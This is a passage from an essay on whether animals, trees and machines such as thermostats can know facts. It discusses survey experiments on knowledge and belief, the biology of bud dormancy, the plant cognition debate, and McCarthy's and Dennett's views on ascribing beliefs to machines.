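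The philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak reject both Davidson's argument and Stich's. They say that the strongest version of such arguments makes human belief too intellectual and so sets too high a standard for animals, according to their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *What it means when animals have beliefs*. The example of small children supports this criticism, since a three-year-old who doesn't know what bones are for can still believe that there is one in the garden. Stich could answer that the child will learn what they are for, whereas Fido can't, but what she learns later has little to do with what she believes now.

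Everyday talk about what animals know often avoids Stich's problem. "Fido knows where the bone is", like the remark about Azzouni's cat Gravy, picks out a fact without specifying how the animal thinks of it, and this is enough to predict where Fido will dig. The problem comes back only if somebody says "Fido knows that there is a bone under the rose bush" and means the words after "that" to describe how things look to Fido.

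### A forgotten date and a collie that barks sums

If knowing didn't require believing, dogs could know facts even if they had no beliefs. People sometimes separate the two. In a 1918 play by Eugene O'Neill, a man keeps watching for a ship that a whaling crew saw floating bottom up three years earlier. His son tells a doctor that "he knows – but he won't believe".

*Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2011) quotes the scene and then reports an experiment on whether non-philosophers also separate knowledge from belief. In one of the experiment's stories, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Queen Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours earlier. The last question is about that date. Before she can recall it, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics and nothing comes to mind, so she decides that she will have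 to guess and writes "1603", which is correct.

The researchers stopped people on a university campus in Wisconsin and offered them a candy bar for answering. Each participant read one story and answered one question, either whether the character *knew* the fact or whether they *believed* it. Thirty people answered each version.

| Character | Said the character knows | Said the character believes |
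|---|---|---|
| Kate, who gets the date right but thinks she is guessing | 87% | 37% |
| Jamie, who screams when a friend turns on a tap after a film about aliens in taps, although only water will come out | 83% | 30% |
| Juliet, a professor who has seen proof that athletes are as capable as other students but treats them as if they weren't | 63% | 23% |
| Tim, who has plenty of evidence that his wife is having an affair but insists that she isn't | 87% | 67% |
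| Ben, who has read that a bridge is closed but drives towards it while listening to music | 67% | 50% |

The gap was statistically significant for Kate, Jamie and Juliet. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel don't think a survey can settle what knowledge is. They wanted to show that it isn't eccentric to think someone can know something without believing it, so that philosophers who deny this have to argue for their view.

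The characters in those stories are all human, but Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, extended the question to a border collie, a cash register and God. The collie, Cassie, solves simple sums, barking four times when someone asks her what 2 + 2 is. This time, the same people answered both whether Cassie knows that 2 + 2 = 4 and whether she believes it. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2013) report in *Belief through thick and thin* that 28% said she knows it but doesn't believe it. Among those who said she knows it, 53% denied that she believes it.

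Murray and colleagues found comparable results in their other three experiments. One concerned Karen, a student whose parents taught her that the earth is the centre of the universe. She still accepts this, but in a physics exam she correctly marks "The earth revolves around the sun" as true. In this case, 46% of participants said that she knows the earth revolves around the sun but doesn't believe it.

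Murray and colleagues' explanation is that believing something requires mental assent, or conviction, and knowing it doesn't. Karen has the information but hasn't assented to it. A dog may never assent to anything, but it could still know things if knowledge doesn't require assent.

However, the results for Cassie may only reflect how people use "believes", which often suggests "doesn't quite know". A teacher who hears "I believe that 2 + 2 = 4" will wonder what the pupil is unsure about. Some participants may have said that Cassie doesn't believe it because they thought that she knows it. This can't explain the answers about Kate, since each participant in that experiment saw only one of the two words, and Kate lacks confidence.

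Denying that knowledge requires belief does less to show that animals know facts than it seems to. Suppose that the cat in Malcolm's example really had gone up the oak. Davidson could then ask whether the dog knows that the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, which is no easier to answer than whether the dog believes it. It would also be no easier for the dog to think of the tree as a tree. Anyone who says that animals know facts has to explain how a fact can be in an animal's mind, whether or not the animal believes it.

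### Stored belief and thin belief

Defenders of the traditional view replied that the surveys had used "believe" in the wrong sense. A woman in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, call this dispositional belief, meaning information that is available to the mind for endorsement, and contrast it with conscious endorsement. They hold that knowledge requires only dispositional belief. Kate has it, because she stored the date when she studied and it presumably guided her "guess". She still has the belief when panic keeps her from retrieving it, just as a glass is still fragile when careful packing keeps it from breaking.

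When Rose and Schaffer asked the same people both questions about Kate, more than half said that she knew the date but didn't believe it. They then asked again, adding that Kate would count as believing it if the date was still stored in her memory, whether or not she could recall it. With this wording and a similar one, about 60% said that she both knew and believed it. The wording nearly supplies the answer, since the story makes clear that Kate had memorised the date. But the result shows that people will call stored information a belief once somebody points out that sense of the word.

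A dog that remembers overnight where it buried a bone clearly stores information, but it may not have a dispositional belief. Rose and Schaffer define such a belief as information available *for endorsement*, and a dog may be unable to endorse anything. Their explanation of Kate's case, that she is temporarily blocked from accessing what she learned, also doesn't apply to Cassie the collie. Murray and colleagues point out that nothing in Cassie's story keeps her from accessing what she has learned, so people who deny that she believes it aren't thinking of such a block.

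Buckwalter and colleagues therefore draw a different distinction, between thin and thick belief. To have a thin belief is just to store something as true, without necessarily liking it, endorsing it, saying it or acting on it. A thick belief adds at least one of these. In their view, knowledge requires thin belief, but people who hear the word "believe" often think of thick belief.

They tested this on the stories about Karen and Cassie, with more than 300 participants for each. Some people got the original story and questions. Others got a story with an added sign of endorsement, in which Karen tells her friends that she can't deny the evidence, or Cassie barks the answers to help other dogs that are stuck. A third group got the original story, but the experimenters replaced the question about belief with one about thinking, such as, "At least on some level, does Cassie think that 2 + 2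 = 4?"

| Version | Knows | Believes, or thinks on some level | Knows but doesn't believe or think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karen, original | 45% | 11% | 37% |
| Karen, with endorsement | 82% | 61% | 29% |
| Karen, "on some level" | 47% | 66% | 12% |
| Cassie, original | 48% | 48% | 16% |
| Cassie, with endorsement | 67% | 66% | 16% |
| Cassie, "on some level" | 49% | 70% | 8% |

Few participants still attributed knowledge without belief when asked whether someone thinks something "at least on some level". The 8% or 12% who did may be little more than noise, since 10–20% of people in earlier studies were willing to say that someone knows a falsehood. In a version about God, 7% of the 102 participants said that God knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but doesn't think so. The phrase "at least on some level" could make people say yes to almost anything, so Buckwalter and colleagues also added it to the question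 about whether Karen knows. Then 80% said that she knows, 81% said that she thinks so, and only 8% said that she knows but doesn't think so.

The added endorsement is less informative in the dog's case. When Cassie helps the other dogs, the share of people crediting her with belief in the sum rises by 18 percentage points, but the share crediting her with knowledge of it rises by 19. The extra sentences may have convinced people that she understands arithmetic rather than that she assents to it. The original finding about Cassie also shrank. In the new sample, only 16% said that she knows the sum without believing it, and Murray and colleagues had treated anything up to 20% as noise.

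A weakness in the argument that animals know no facts is that it needs a single sense of "belief" in which knowing requires belief and belief requires language. Knowing plausibly requires thin belief, which is storing something as true, but it isn't plausible that only creatures with a language can do that. If "belief" means something closer to conviction, it may well require language, but many people don't think that knowing requires conviction.

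Davidson might say that a dog can know a fact without believing it, because a dog can't store anything *as true* unless it understands that what it stores could be false. But a dog can treat something as true without having the concept of truth. We can tell that Fido takes the bone to be under the rose bush, and isn't just picturing it there, because he digs there when he is hungry. A belief in this thin sense doesn't have to lead to action, but action is the main evidence for one in an animal that can't talk.

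Buckwalter and colleagues left the cash register out of their experiments because it raises hard questions about what has a mind. In a footnote, though, they suggest that it sounds less odd to say that a simple organism or a computer "on some level thinks" something than to say that it believes it. Thin belief may require so little that machines have it too.

### Recognising knowledge before belief

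The traditional analysis suggests that people decide whether somebody knows something by first working out what that person believes and then checking whether the belief is true and well founded. Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, in *Knowledge before Belief*, argue that this has the psychology backwards. They review evidence that people's ability to recognise knowledge is more basic than their ability to recognise belief:

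- Non-human primates can tell what others know, but not what they believe.
- Children recognise knowledge at a younger age than belief.
- Some patients who have trouble attributing beliefs may still be able to attribute knowledge.
- Adults probably keep track of what others know automatically, which they don't seem to do with beliefs.
- Adults also answer questions about knowledge faster than equivalent questions about belief.

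The difference in speed is open to dispute because, as Dudley and Vogel suggest, "thinks" may take longer to interpret than "knows". The comparisons with primates and young children are stronger evidence, because experimenters can make them without using either word.

Researchers have to check that an animal or child in such an experiment is recognising knowledge and not something simpler, so Phillips and colleagues look for four features. The animal or child must treat only truths as known, must not count a belief that is true by luck as knowledge, and must be able to credit others with knowing things that it doesn't know itself. It must also recognise more than what others can see, because knowledge isn't tied to one sense.

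It makes sense that recognising knowledge should be simpler than recognising belief. John can believe that his keys are in his pocket even if they are somewhere else, so to keep track of his beliefs I have to separate his view of the world from mine. If I think of him as knowing where his keys are, I can use my own view for both of us and only need to note that he has access to that part of it.

This would help to explain why people so readily say that animals know things. When Gravy the cat scratches at the cabinet, her host already knows that it contains cat food and only has to see that Gravy is responding to that fact. He doesn't have to work out what she believes or whether she has any idea what a cabinet is. People could do the same with anything that responds reliably to its surroundings, so they may come to credit plants and machines with knowledge just as easily.

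Phillips and colleagues propose that the main function of recognising knowledge is to help people learn from others about the world. People can learn from animals too. A woman whose dog stops and growls at a dark hedge may say that he knows what is in there, although she doesn't know herself. She can't ask him what it is, as she could ask a person, but she has learned from him that something is there.

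Still, people's ability to recognise knowledge without thinking about belief doesn't show that there can be knowledge without belief. A toddler can pick out squares without having any idea of an angle, even though every square has four angles. And the fact that we easily say Gravy knows something doesn't make it true.

### What counts when people judge a stranger

The examples of Kate and Cassie are unusual. In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues studied what governs people's judgements in more ordinary cases. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis and recruited 1,295 American adults, matched to the population in age, gender and political affiliation. Each participant read 16 short descriptions of a man called Steve and said whether he knows a certain claim. Half of the possible descriptions were about an invented astrophysical phenomenon called the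 Galactic Pulse, and half were about whether nitrous oxide emissions speed up climate change.

The descriptions varied independently in whether the claim was true, whether Steve was confident or uncertain about it, and whether his grounds were strong or weak. The grounds could come from scientists, members of the participant's own party or members of the opposing party. Truth, belief and good grounds are the three conditions of the traditional analysis of knowledge.

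Steve's confidence mattered most. Participants were 42 percentage points less likely to say he knew the claim when he was uncertain, and 18 points more likely when the claim was true. The quality and source of his grounds made little difference, and in the climate version the difference was not statistically reliable. When Steve was confident and the claim was false, participants still said he knew it about half the time. They said so 31% of the time when the claim was true and scientists had given him strong grounds, but he was uncertain.

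Fischer and colleagues conclude that people treat strong belief as nearly required for knowledge, and truth as helpful but optional. The claim about truth is hard to accept as an account of the verb "know", because people withdraw "she knows the meeting is off" when they learn that it isn't. Some participants may have answered from Steve's point of view, as people do when they say that everyone once *knew* stress caused ulcers.

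Readers seem to be looking for some sign that the person has taken the information in, which would explain why confidence matters for Steve but not for Kate. Kate had no confidence, but she had memorised the date and wrote it down correctly, so readers could see that she still had it, and 87% credited her with knowledge. Confidence is the only such sign in Steve's story. When he is uncertain, he has only heard a claim and not made up his mind about it, so he may not even have a thin belief.

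Participants cared so little about Steve's grounds that this may help explain why they credit animals with knowledge. A dog barking at the foot of the oak looks confident, though it can't give reasons for thinking that there is a cat in the tree. If people don't ask for good reasons even from an adult with views on astrophysics, they are unlikely to require them from a dog.

### Animal knowledge as a kind of knowledge

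The most influential philosophers whose theories of knowledge include animals are two Americans, Ernest Sosa and Hilary Kornblith. Both define knowledge as a kind of belief, so in their theories an animal must have a belief of some sort to know something, but it doesn't have to be able to defend that belief.

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot can hit the target, show skill, and hit the target *because of* the archer's skill. A skilful shot that one gust blows off course and another blows back hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Sosa calls a belief apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, and says that an apt belief is animal knowledge. On this account, a dog has animal knowledge of where its bone is if it digs in the right place because its memory works well, but not if it finds the bone by digging at random.

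For reflective knowledge, the believer must also have an apt belief that the first belief is apt, which requires some view of where the first belief came from and how far to trust that source. Fido presumably has no such view. Sosa can therefore agree with Davidson that thinking about one's own beliefs is important, but deny that it is necessary for knowing where a bone is. People also have a great deal of animal knowledge, since they seldom consider whether they can trust their eyes.

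The main objection, pressed by Kornblith, is that reflection doesn't produce a separate and better kind of knowledge. Checking a belief is a mental process that, like memory or eyesight, can be reliable or unreliable. People often give confident but false explanations of why they believe what they do. If reflection makes a belief more reliable, it helps in the same way that better eyesight would. Sosa can reply that a person who has checked a belief deserves credit for getting it right in a way that a dog doesn't. Even if that is true, it is a reason to admire the person more, and it doesn't obviously show that the person has a different kind of knowledge.

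Kornblith argues in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002) that there is only one kind of knowledge. He treats it as a natural kind, like gold or water. Chemists found out what gold is by examining samples of it rather than asking people what they mean by the word, and Kornblith thinks philosophers should study knowledge in the same way. The relevant science is cognitive ethology, which studies the minds of animals in their natural surroundings. He concludes that knowledge, in both humans and other animals, is true belief that comes from a reliable process.

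Suppose a jay hides seeds in autumn and finds them again in winter. We can explain why it flies to a certain log by saying that it is hungry and believes there are seeds under the log. If we add that the belief is true, we can also explain why it gets a meal. We don't need to mention knowledge in either explanation. Kornblith says that biologists need the concept of knowledge when they ask why jays that live like this have survived. Their memory for hiding places has to produce true beliefs reliably, because jays that were right about where their seeds were only by luck would starve.

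Critics reply that the word "knowledge" adds nothing here, because biologists can say that jays have a reliable memory that usually gives them true beliefs about where the seeds are, without calling those beliefs knowledge. Kornblith has a reasonable answer. He thinks that true beliefs from a reliable source are knowledge, so biologists who describe such beliefs are describing knowledge whether or not they use the word, just as a chemist who describes the atoms in a gold ring is describing gold. But this answer assumes that "know" refers to reliably produced true belief. The people who said that an uncertain Steve didn't know the claim, although it was true and he had strong scientific grounds for it, may have meant something else by the word.

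## Whether a tree knows when spring has come

An apple tree with unreliable timing would lose its blossom to frost, just as a jay with an unreliable memory would starve. Trees have therefore evolved a fairly dependable mechanism for opening their buds in spring. Whether the tree knows that spring has come depends partly on how this mechanism works.

### From autumn to bud burst

Most of what biologists know about the process comes from poplars and from fruit trees such as peach and apple. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular advances in bud dormancy in trees*, describe a yearly cycle with four main steps:

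1. In late summer or autumn, the tip of the shoot stops growing and forms a bud. Shortening days are enough to cause this in poplar and spruce, while apple and peach respond mainly to low temperatures.
2. The bud becomes dormant. A hormone called abscisic acid builds up, and a substance called callose blocks the tiny channels between cells, so signals that promote growth can't get through. At this stage, warm weather doesn't open the bud.
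3. Weeks of winter cold gradually end the dormancy. The amount of cold needed differs between species, and even between populations of one species.
4. Warm weather makes the bud swell and open.

The longer the cold lasts, the less warmth a bud needs afterwards to open. After a very long chill, birch buds can open while it is still cold. In some species, including beech, the buds also respond to the longer days of spring, which gives them some protection against opening too early in a warm February.

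Since the effect of the cold lasts, something in the bud must record it. The best candidates are genes called *DAM* in fruit trees and *SVL* in poplar. They promote dormancy and are most active in dormant buds, but cold reduces their activity. Biologists first found the *DAM* genes by studying a mutant peach that never stops growing. A peach tree in which one of these genes works poorly needs less cold, though it still needs some. Cold also switches on a poplar gene called *FT1*, and poplars without a working copy don't open their buds after a cold period.

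This account has gaps. As dormancy ends, chemical marks change on the proteins that package the *DAM* genes. These marks could be the record of cold, but Ding and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that they cause the bud to wake. Another gap is that poplars with extra *SVL* activity opened their buds at about the usual time outdoors. *From chill to bloom*, a 2026 review of peach and other fruit trees, suggests hydrogen peroxide as another possible marker, because its level in the bud peaks at about the time the tree has had enough cold.

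Biologists understand much better how cold is recorded in *Arabidopsis*, a small weed related to mustard, than in trees. In *Arabidopsis*, cold silences a gene called *FLC* that blocks flowering. This silencing works only in dividing cells, but a tree's leaf buds come out of dormancy after their cells have stopped dividing. Cold allows *Arabidopsis* to start making flowers, whereas an apple tree starts its flowers the summer before and needs the cold to finish them.

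### A warm February

FATES, a computer model of the world's vegetation, uses a formula that Botta and colleagues published in 2000 to calculate when trees come into leaf:

warmth needed = −68 + 638 × e^(−0.01 × chilling days)

In the Northern Hemisphere, a chilling day is any day since 1 November with an average temperature below 5 °C. To measure warmth, we add up the average temperature of each day since 1 January, leaving out days below zero. A day at 12 °C adds 12 "degree days". The buds open at 570 degree days if there have been no chilling days, at 319 after 50 chilling days, and at 167 after 100.

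Suppose the gardener's village has had 90 chilling days by the end of January, and no January day has averaged above freezing. The buds then need 191 degree days and have had none. The table shows three versions of the next few weeks. In each, if the buds are still closed when March begins, every day in March is 6 °C.

| | Ordinary February | One warm week | Long warm spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in February | 1 °C | 12 °C for 7 days, then 1 °C | 12 °C from 1 February |
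| Chilling days when the buds open | 118 | 111 | 90 |
| Degree days needed by then | 128 | 142 | 191 |
| Buds open on | 17 March | 7 March | 16 February |

An ordinary February adds 28 chilling days, which lower the requirement to 128 degree days. It also adds 28 degree days, and each day in March adds six more, so the total passes 128 on 17 March.

The warm week supplies only 84 of the 191 degree days needed, so the buds stay shut. The gardener was right to tell his neighbour during a mild week in February that the tree wouldn't flower yet. In the last version, the warmth lasts long enough to open the buds on 16 February, and the returning frost kills the blossom.

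The weather in this example is invented, and the formula describes vegetation in general, not apple trees. But experiments with real trees support the basic pattern. For *The Impact of Winter and Spring Temperatures on Temperate Tree Budburst Dates* (2012), Fu, Campioli and colleagues grew birch, oak and beech saplings in chambers in Antwerp and heated some of the chambers by 6 °C. Heating made buds burst earlier even when it stopped in late February, although heating in spring had a stronger effect. They also fitted several models to part of their data and tested them on the rest. A model of the same form as the one in FATES was typically wrong by five to six and a half days. The most accurate model, which starts adding up warmth only after the tree has had enough cold, was wrong by about four days or less.

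Trees outdoors make the same error. Wang (2026) reports in *If you can’t find a Utah peach this year* that early heat followed by a late frost can destroy a harvest within hours, and that climate change is making this more common. In December 2026, cherry and crab apple trees in Shanghai flowered when unusual warmth followed a cold spell. The botanist Qin Yalong says in *“坏回暖”骗花反季开* ("'Bad warming' tricks flowers into blooming out of season"; CCTV News, 2026) that the warmth falsely signalled to the plants that spring had come. Trees that were old, sick, or near a wall or water were more likely to flower.

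### Mistaken or merely triggered

The apple tree that opened its buds on 16 February didn't know that spring had come, because spring hadn't come and "know" is factive (only what is true can be known). People say that the weather tricked the tree, which suggests that it had a false belief but doesn't prove it, since a burglar can trick a lock with a bent wire and a lock has no beliefs. If the tree did have a false belief, it presumably has a true one in ordinary years, and may then know that spring has come.

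Opening its buds too early is bad for a tree. *Perceiving Plants* contrasts plants with puddles, which also respond to warmth, in their case by evaporating. Many of a plant's responses have a purpose and so can go wrong, whereas a puddle's evaporation has no purpose to fail at. But a failure isn't always a mistake. Indigestion, for example, is a failure of digestion, but it doesn't involve being mistaken about anything.

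The American philosopher Fred Dretske explains what would make a state like the tree's a belief. He wanted an account of knowledge that left room for frogs and dogs, so he avoided requirements such as having reasons or evidence. In his account, set out in Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, knowledge gained through perception is belief caused by information. His definition of information, applied to the tree, is this:

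Open buds carry the information that spring has come if and only if the probability that spring has come, given that the buds are open, is 1. (Without the buds as a sign, it must be less than 1.)

If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls, we can't know without looking that it is red. Dretske concludes that the high probability isn't enough to give us the information that it is.

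This is a problem for the apple tree even in good years. If a long warm spell in February would also open the buds, then open buds make it likely, but not certain, that spring has come. Dretske allows us to ignore some possibilities. The spring in a voltmeter could suddenly weaken, but as long as this isn't a realistic worry, the needle still carries information about the voltage. Similarly, in a place where long warm spells never happen in winter, open buds carry the information that spring has come. If the climate changes and such spells become a real possibility, the buds no longer carry that information, although nothing in the tree has changed. They still carry the information that warm weather has followed a cold period.

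On Stalnaker's broad definition of knowledge as information that can guide action, this might be enough for the tree to know something about the season. Dretske also requires a belief. Nothing can carry the information that spring has come unless spring has in fact come, but a belief can be false. He compares beliefs to the symbols on a map. Blue ink means water because mapmakers use it to show water, and it still means water if a careless mapmaker puts it in the wrong place.

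In Dretske's view, learning can give a state in the brain a similar role. Adults show a child birds and other things until something in her head responds to birds. If she then calls an aeroplane a bird, she has a false belief, because a state whose job is to indicate birds has occurred when no bird was there. Nobody has trained the apple tree, but Dretske leaves room for innate concepts. We could therefore say that natural selection gave the buds the job of indicating spring, and that they indicated it falsely in February.

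It is hard to show that the buds' job is to indicate *spring*. Dretske raises a similar question about a child who is learning what water is. All the samples she sees contain oxygen, so she might be learning to recognise oxygen. We can find out by showing her rust, which contains oxygen but isn't water. Flower growers have in effect run this kind of test on plants. They use cold stores and greenhouses to make peonies and azaleas flower early, as CCTV News mentions. These plants flower after cold followed by warmth, without any spring, so their buds seem to respond to that sequence. The apple tree had also had cold followed by warmth on 16 February. If its buds indicate only that sequence, they indicated it correctly, and the tree was triggered without being mistaken.

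This test may be too strict, because animals respond to imitations too, as Fido would to a fake bone. But if he bites through it and finds plastic, he can lose interest and look elsewhere. The bud can't correct itself in a comparable way. Snow after a warm spell is a sign that spring hasn't come yet, so it should weaken a belief that spring has come. But in the FATES formula, each snowy day counts as another chilling day, which reduces the warmth that the buds still need.

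The same belief can also lead to different actions, depending on the desires and fears it combines with. Someone who believes that spring has come may plant beans, put away her winter coat or book a holiday. The state of a bud, by contrast, affects only the growth of that bud and its shoot.

### A warbler and a calendar

A willow warbler spending the winter in Africa can't feel the weather in Sweden. It sets off north at the right time because of the changing length of the day and an internal yearly clock, and it doesn't have to learn to respond to either. Its departure alone is therefore no better evidence of a belief about spring than a tree's opening buds are. Unlike the tree, however, the bird can search elsewhere if it arrives to find snow and no insects. This suggests that it has beliefs about food, and perhaps knows where some is, even if it has no idea what spring is.

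A woman who reads on a calendar that it is 25 March can know that spring has come. In Dretske's terms, the calendar carries that information, and the information causes her belief. If someone has turned the page a month too early, her belief is false, and she can correct it by looking at her phone. She can also stand under an apple tree in blossom on 16 February and know that it isn't spring. But she can't learn from the calendar whether this year's weather has been warm enough for apple blossom, while the tree responds to that warmth directly.

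### The dispute over plant cognition

Dretske thinks that information usually becomes belief through learning, so it matters whether plants can learn. Scientists disagree about this, and about whether plants think or feel. In *Plant cognition after Darwin*, Pecere (2026) traces the argument back to Charles Darwin, who compared the tip of a root to the brain of a simple animal.

The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas defines plant intelligence as "adaptively variable growth and development during the lifetime of the individual". An apple tree that adjusts its growth to the weather meets this definition, but so would almost any plant, and the definition does not mention belief. The philosopher Paco Calvo argues that plants perceive and act in a coordinated and purposeful way, and that this requires information processing but not neurons. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are Plants Cognitive*, add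 that plant behaviour is flexible and anticipatory and includes much more than fixed reflexes.

The botanist Lincoln Taiz and his colleagues think such language treats plants too much like people. They argue that regulation happens throughout a plant, so the root tip isn't its brain, and that calling the whole plant a brain would make the comparison useless. Calvo and Trewavas replied that the charge of treating plants like people is circular. They have a point, since the charge is fair only if plants don't learn or perceive.

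Monica Gagliano and her colleagues tried to show that peas can learn. They grew pea seedlings in a Y-shaped maze and used the breeze from a fan to signal where light would appear. About two-thirds of the shoots later grew in the direction the fan had signalled. When Markel repeated the experiment, only half did, as expected by chance. Gagliano's group answered that Markel's set-up was different. Until others can reproduce the result, it is weak evidence that peas learn.

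In a 2026 study at William & Mary, Vishton and colleagues exposed mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves, to a repeating three-day pattern of light and dark. The plants' movements changed quickly at first and then settled down, as a rat's performance does when it learns a sequence. An internal clock adjusting to a new schedule could produce the same result. To test that explanation, the researchers varied the length of the cycles at random. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover Plants Can Count and May Be Smarter Than We Thought*, the pattern broke down only when cycles were shorter than 12 hours or longer than 24. This makes a simple clock less likely, but it doesn't show that the plants believed anything.

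Researchers sympathetic to plant learning don't accept every claim about it. Novoplansky, Souza and colleagues write in *Exploring the complex information processes underlying plant behavior* that plants show agency and learning, but Novoplansky has criticised a claim that trees can sense a solar eclipse. The plant ecologist James Cahill says in *New critique debunks claim that trees can sense a solar eclipse* that the original study should have tested several hypotheses instead of concentrating on one.

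Some of the dispute is about consciousness, which is a separate question. In *Debunking a myth* (2021), Mallatt, Blatt, Taiz and colleagues argue against 12 claims made by people who think plants have conscious experiences. Even if the paper is right about all 12, it doesn't follow that plants know nothing, since people still know things during dreamless sleep. Evidence that plants respond flexibly doesn't show that they feel anything, either. When Segundo-Ortin and Calvo later argued that plants might be sentient, Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues objected that the two had assumed a plant must be either hardwired or sentient.

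Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, takes a position between the two sides and defends a minimal kind of plant cognition without consciousness. It requires a plant to:

- combine several signals in a way that depends on the context;
- choose flexibly between different responses;
- keep or use information after the stimulus has gone;
- adjust as a whole organism, in a way that a simple link between stimulus and response can't explain.

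Buds do well on two of these conditions. They respond to cold and warmth in combination, and they keep a record of the cold for weeks. But a bud can only vary when it opens, which is hardly a choice between different responses.

The tree also probably doesn't adjust as a whole. Ding and colleagues report that leaf buds and flower buds on fruit trees come out of dormancy at different times. Pecere quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who describes a plant as partly an individual and partly a community. If the branches beside a warm wall flowered in February while the others stayed bare, we wouldn't say that part of the tree believed spring had come.

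An experiment could show whether trees learn from false springs. Researchers could expose young apple trees to several winters in which a warm spell comes just before a hard frost, and expose other trees to the same amounts of warmth and frost in the opposite order. If the first group later waited for more warmth before opening their buds, and frost damage couldn't explain the delay, their timing would depend on what had followed warm spells in the past. Dretske's account would then give some support to saying that a tree that opened its buds too early had made a mistake.

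## Whether thermostats and language models know anything

A thermostat responds to temperature, as an apple bud does, but we know how it works. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which starts the furnace. An engineer can explain this without mentioning beliefs. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who invented the term "artificial intelligence", nevertheless argued that thermostats have beliefs.

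### A thermostat with three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy describes a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too warm, and otherwise does nothing. McCarthy says it can have three beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK). It has no opinion about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. McCarthy says it doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", because the words are part of our language, not the thermostat's.

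The American philosopher John Searle called this his favourite exaggerated claim about computers. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls that when he asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, McCarthy listed the three.

McCarthy admitted that he chose the thermostat example partly as a provocation, but he also proposed a serious test for ascribing beliefs to machines. He thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes something if this gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He preferred to ascribe beliefs that are consistent, that change sensibly with what the machine observes and that explain its behaviour as a way of reaching its goals. He also thought we should ascribe as few beliefs as possible, and so none to a stone.

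When the upstairs rooms of his house got too hot, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither did; a valve had stuck, so the hot water kept flowing. The questions were sensible, but a plumber could have asked whether either thermostat was reading too low and learned just as much. For a device this simple, "believes" adds nothing to "reads", and McCarthy himself says that the benefit is modest.

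He also asks whether a thermostat still knows that the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He would like to say that it does, because this tells the repairer that the sensor works and the fault is elsewhere. On Stalnaker's broad definition, the thermostat no longer knows this, because knowing something means having information that can guide action, and the bent strip no longer affects anything. A woman who can't move still knows that she is cold, because she can use the information in other ways, such as planning what to ask the nurse for, but the thermostat could use it only to control the furnace.

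### A thermometer that speaks

Suppose a thermometer says the temperature aloud whenever somebody looks at it with raised eyebrows, and is always right. A friend who always gives the right temperature when asked seems to know it. The obvious reason to deny that the thermometer knows it too is that thermometers have no beliefs, but an onlooker who has only heard the answers has the same evidence about both.

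One response is that the friend has a belief and the thermometer doesn't. The American philosopher Keith Lehrer invented a case that makes this answer look incomplete. A surgeon has secretly put a tiny thermometer and computer into a man's head, and they cause him to have accurate thoughts about the temperature. He has no idea why he has these thoughts, and he accepts them without checking. When he thinks it is 104 degrees, his belief is true and comes from a reliable process. Lehrer held that the man still doesn't know it is 104 degrees. Kornblith, who defines knowledge as reliably produced true belief, would have to say that he does.

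Lehrer's verdict is plausible because the man treats his thoughts so uncritically. The friend, by contrast, can say that she looked at the gauge by the back door, and if someone points out that the gauge is in full sun, she can check another. The speaking thermometer, left in the sun, would keep announcing 40 degrees. This difference doesn't show while all the answers are right, so the onlooker would have to challenge the answers to find it.

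Dretske points out in *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing* that the alcohol in a household thermometer can indicate the temperature falsely only because we have given it the job of indicating temperature. If someone pours the alcohol into a medicine bottle, it still expands and contracts, but it is no longer right or wrong about anything. The same applies to McCarthy's thermostat. Nothing in its metal strip refers to rooms, and if its owner moved it to a fish tank, it would do exactly what it did before.

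### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett went further than McCarthy. In *True Believers* (1981), he compares three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery.

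When we take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do what serves those wants. People use this strategy on each other all day. Dennett says it also works on mammals, birds, fish and even clams, since a clam that believes there is danger keeps its shell closed until it is convinced the danger has passed. From the same stance, a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows it would lose its rook, and a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room is warm enough.

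He also applies it to apple trees. Where spring storms come late, he advises planting varieties that are "particularly cautious about concluding that it is spring". The advice is sound because a variety that needs more warmth before its buds open will lose less blossom, and a gardener can choose it well without knowing about dormancy genes.

Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and "voluminously" by adopting the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense, not just something we usefully pretend has beliefs. Whether something has beliefs is then an objective matter, although only someone who adopts the stance can see the pattern in its behaviour.

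Many philosophers thought that Dennett's account gave beliefs to far too many things. His own examples include lightning. An electrician once explained to him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best, and this explanation helped to protect his water pump. Dennett can answer that attributing beliefs to something has to yield many predictions. If we know that a friend believes the room is cold, we can predict that she will close the window, fetch a jumper or turn down an ice cream, depending on what else she wants, whereas knowing that a thermostat "believes" it lets us predict only that a switch will close. But this makes belief depend on the number of predictions without specifying how many are enough.

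### A sharper test than usefulness

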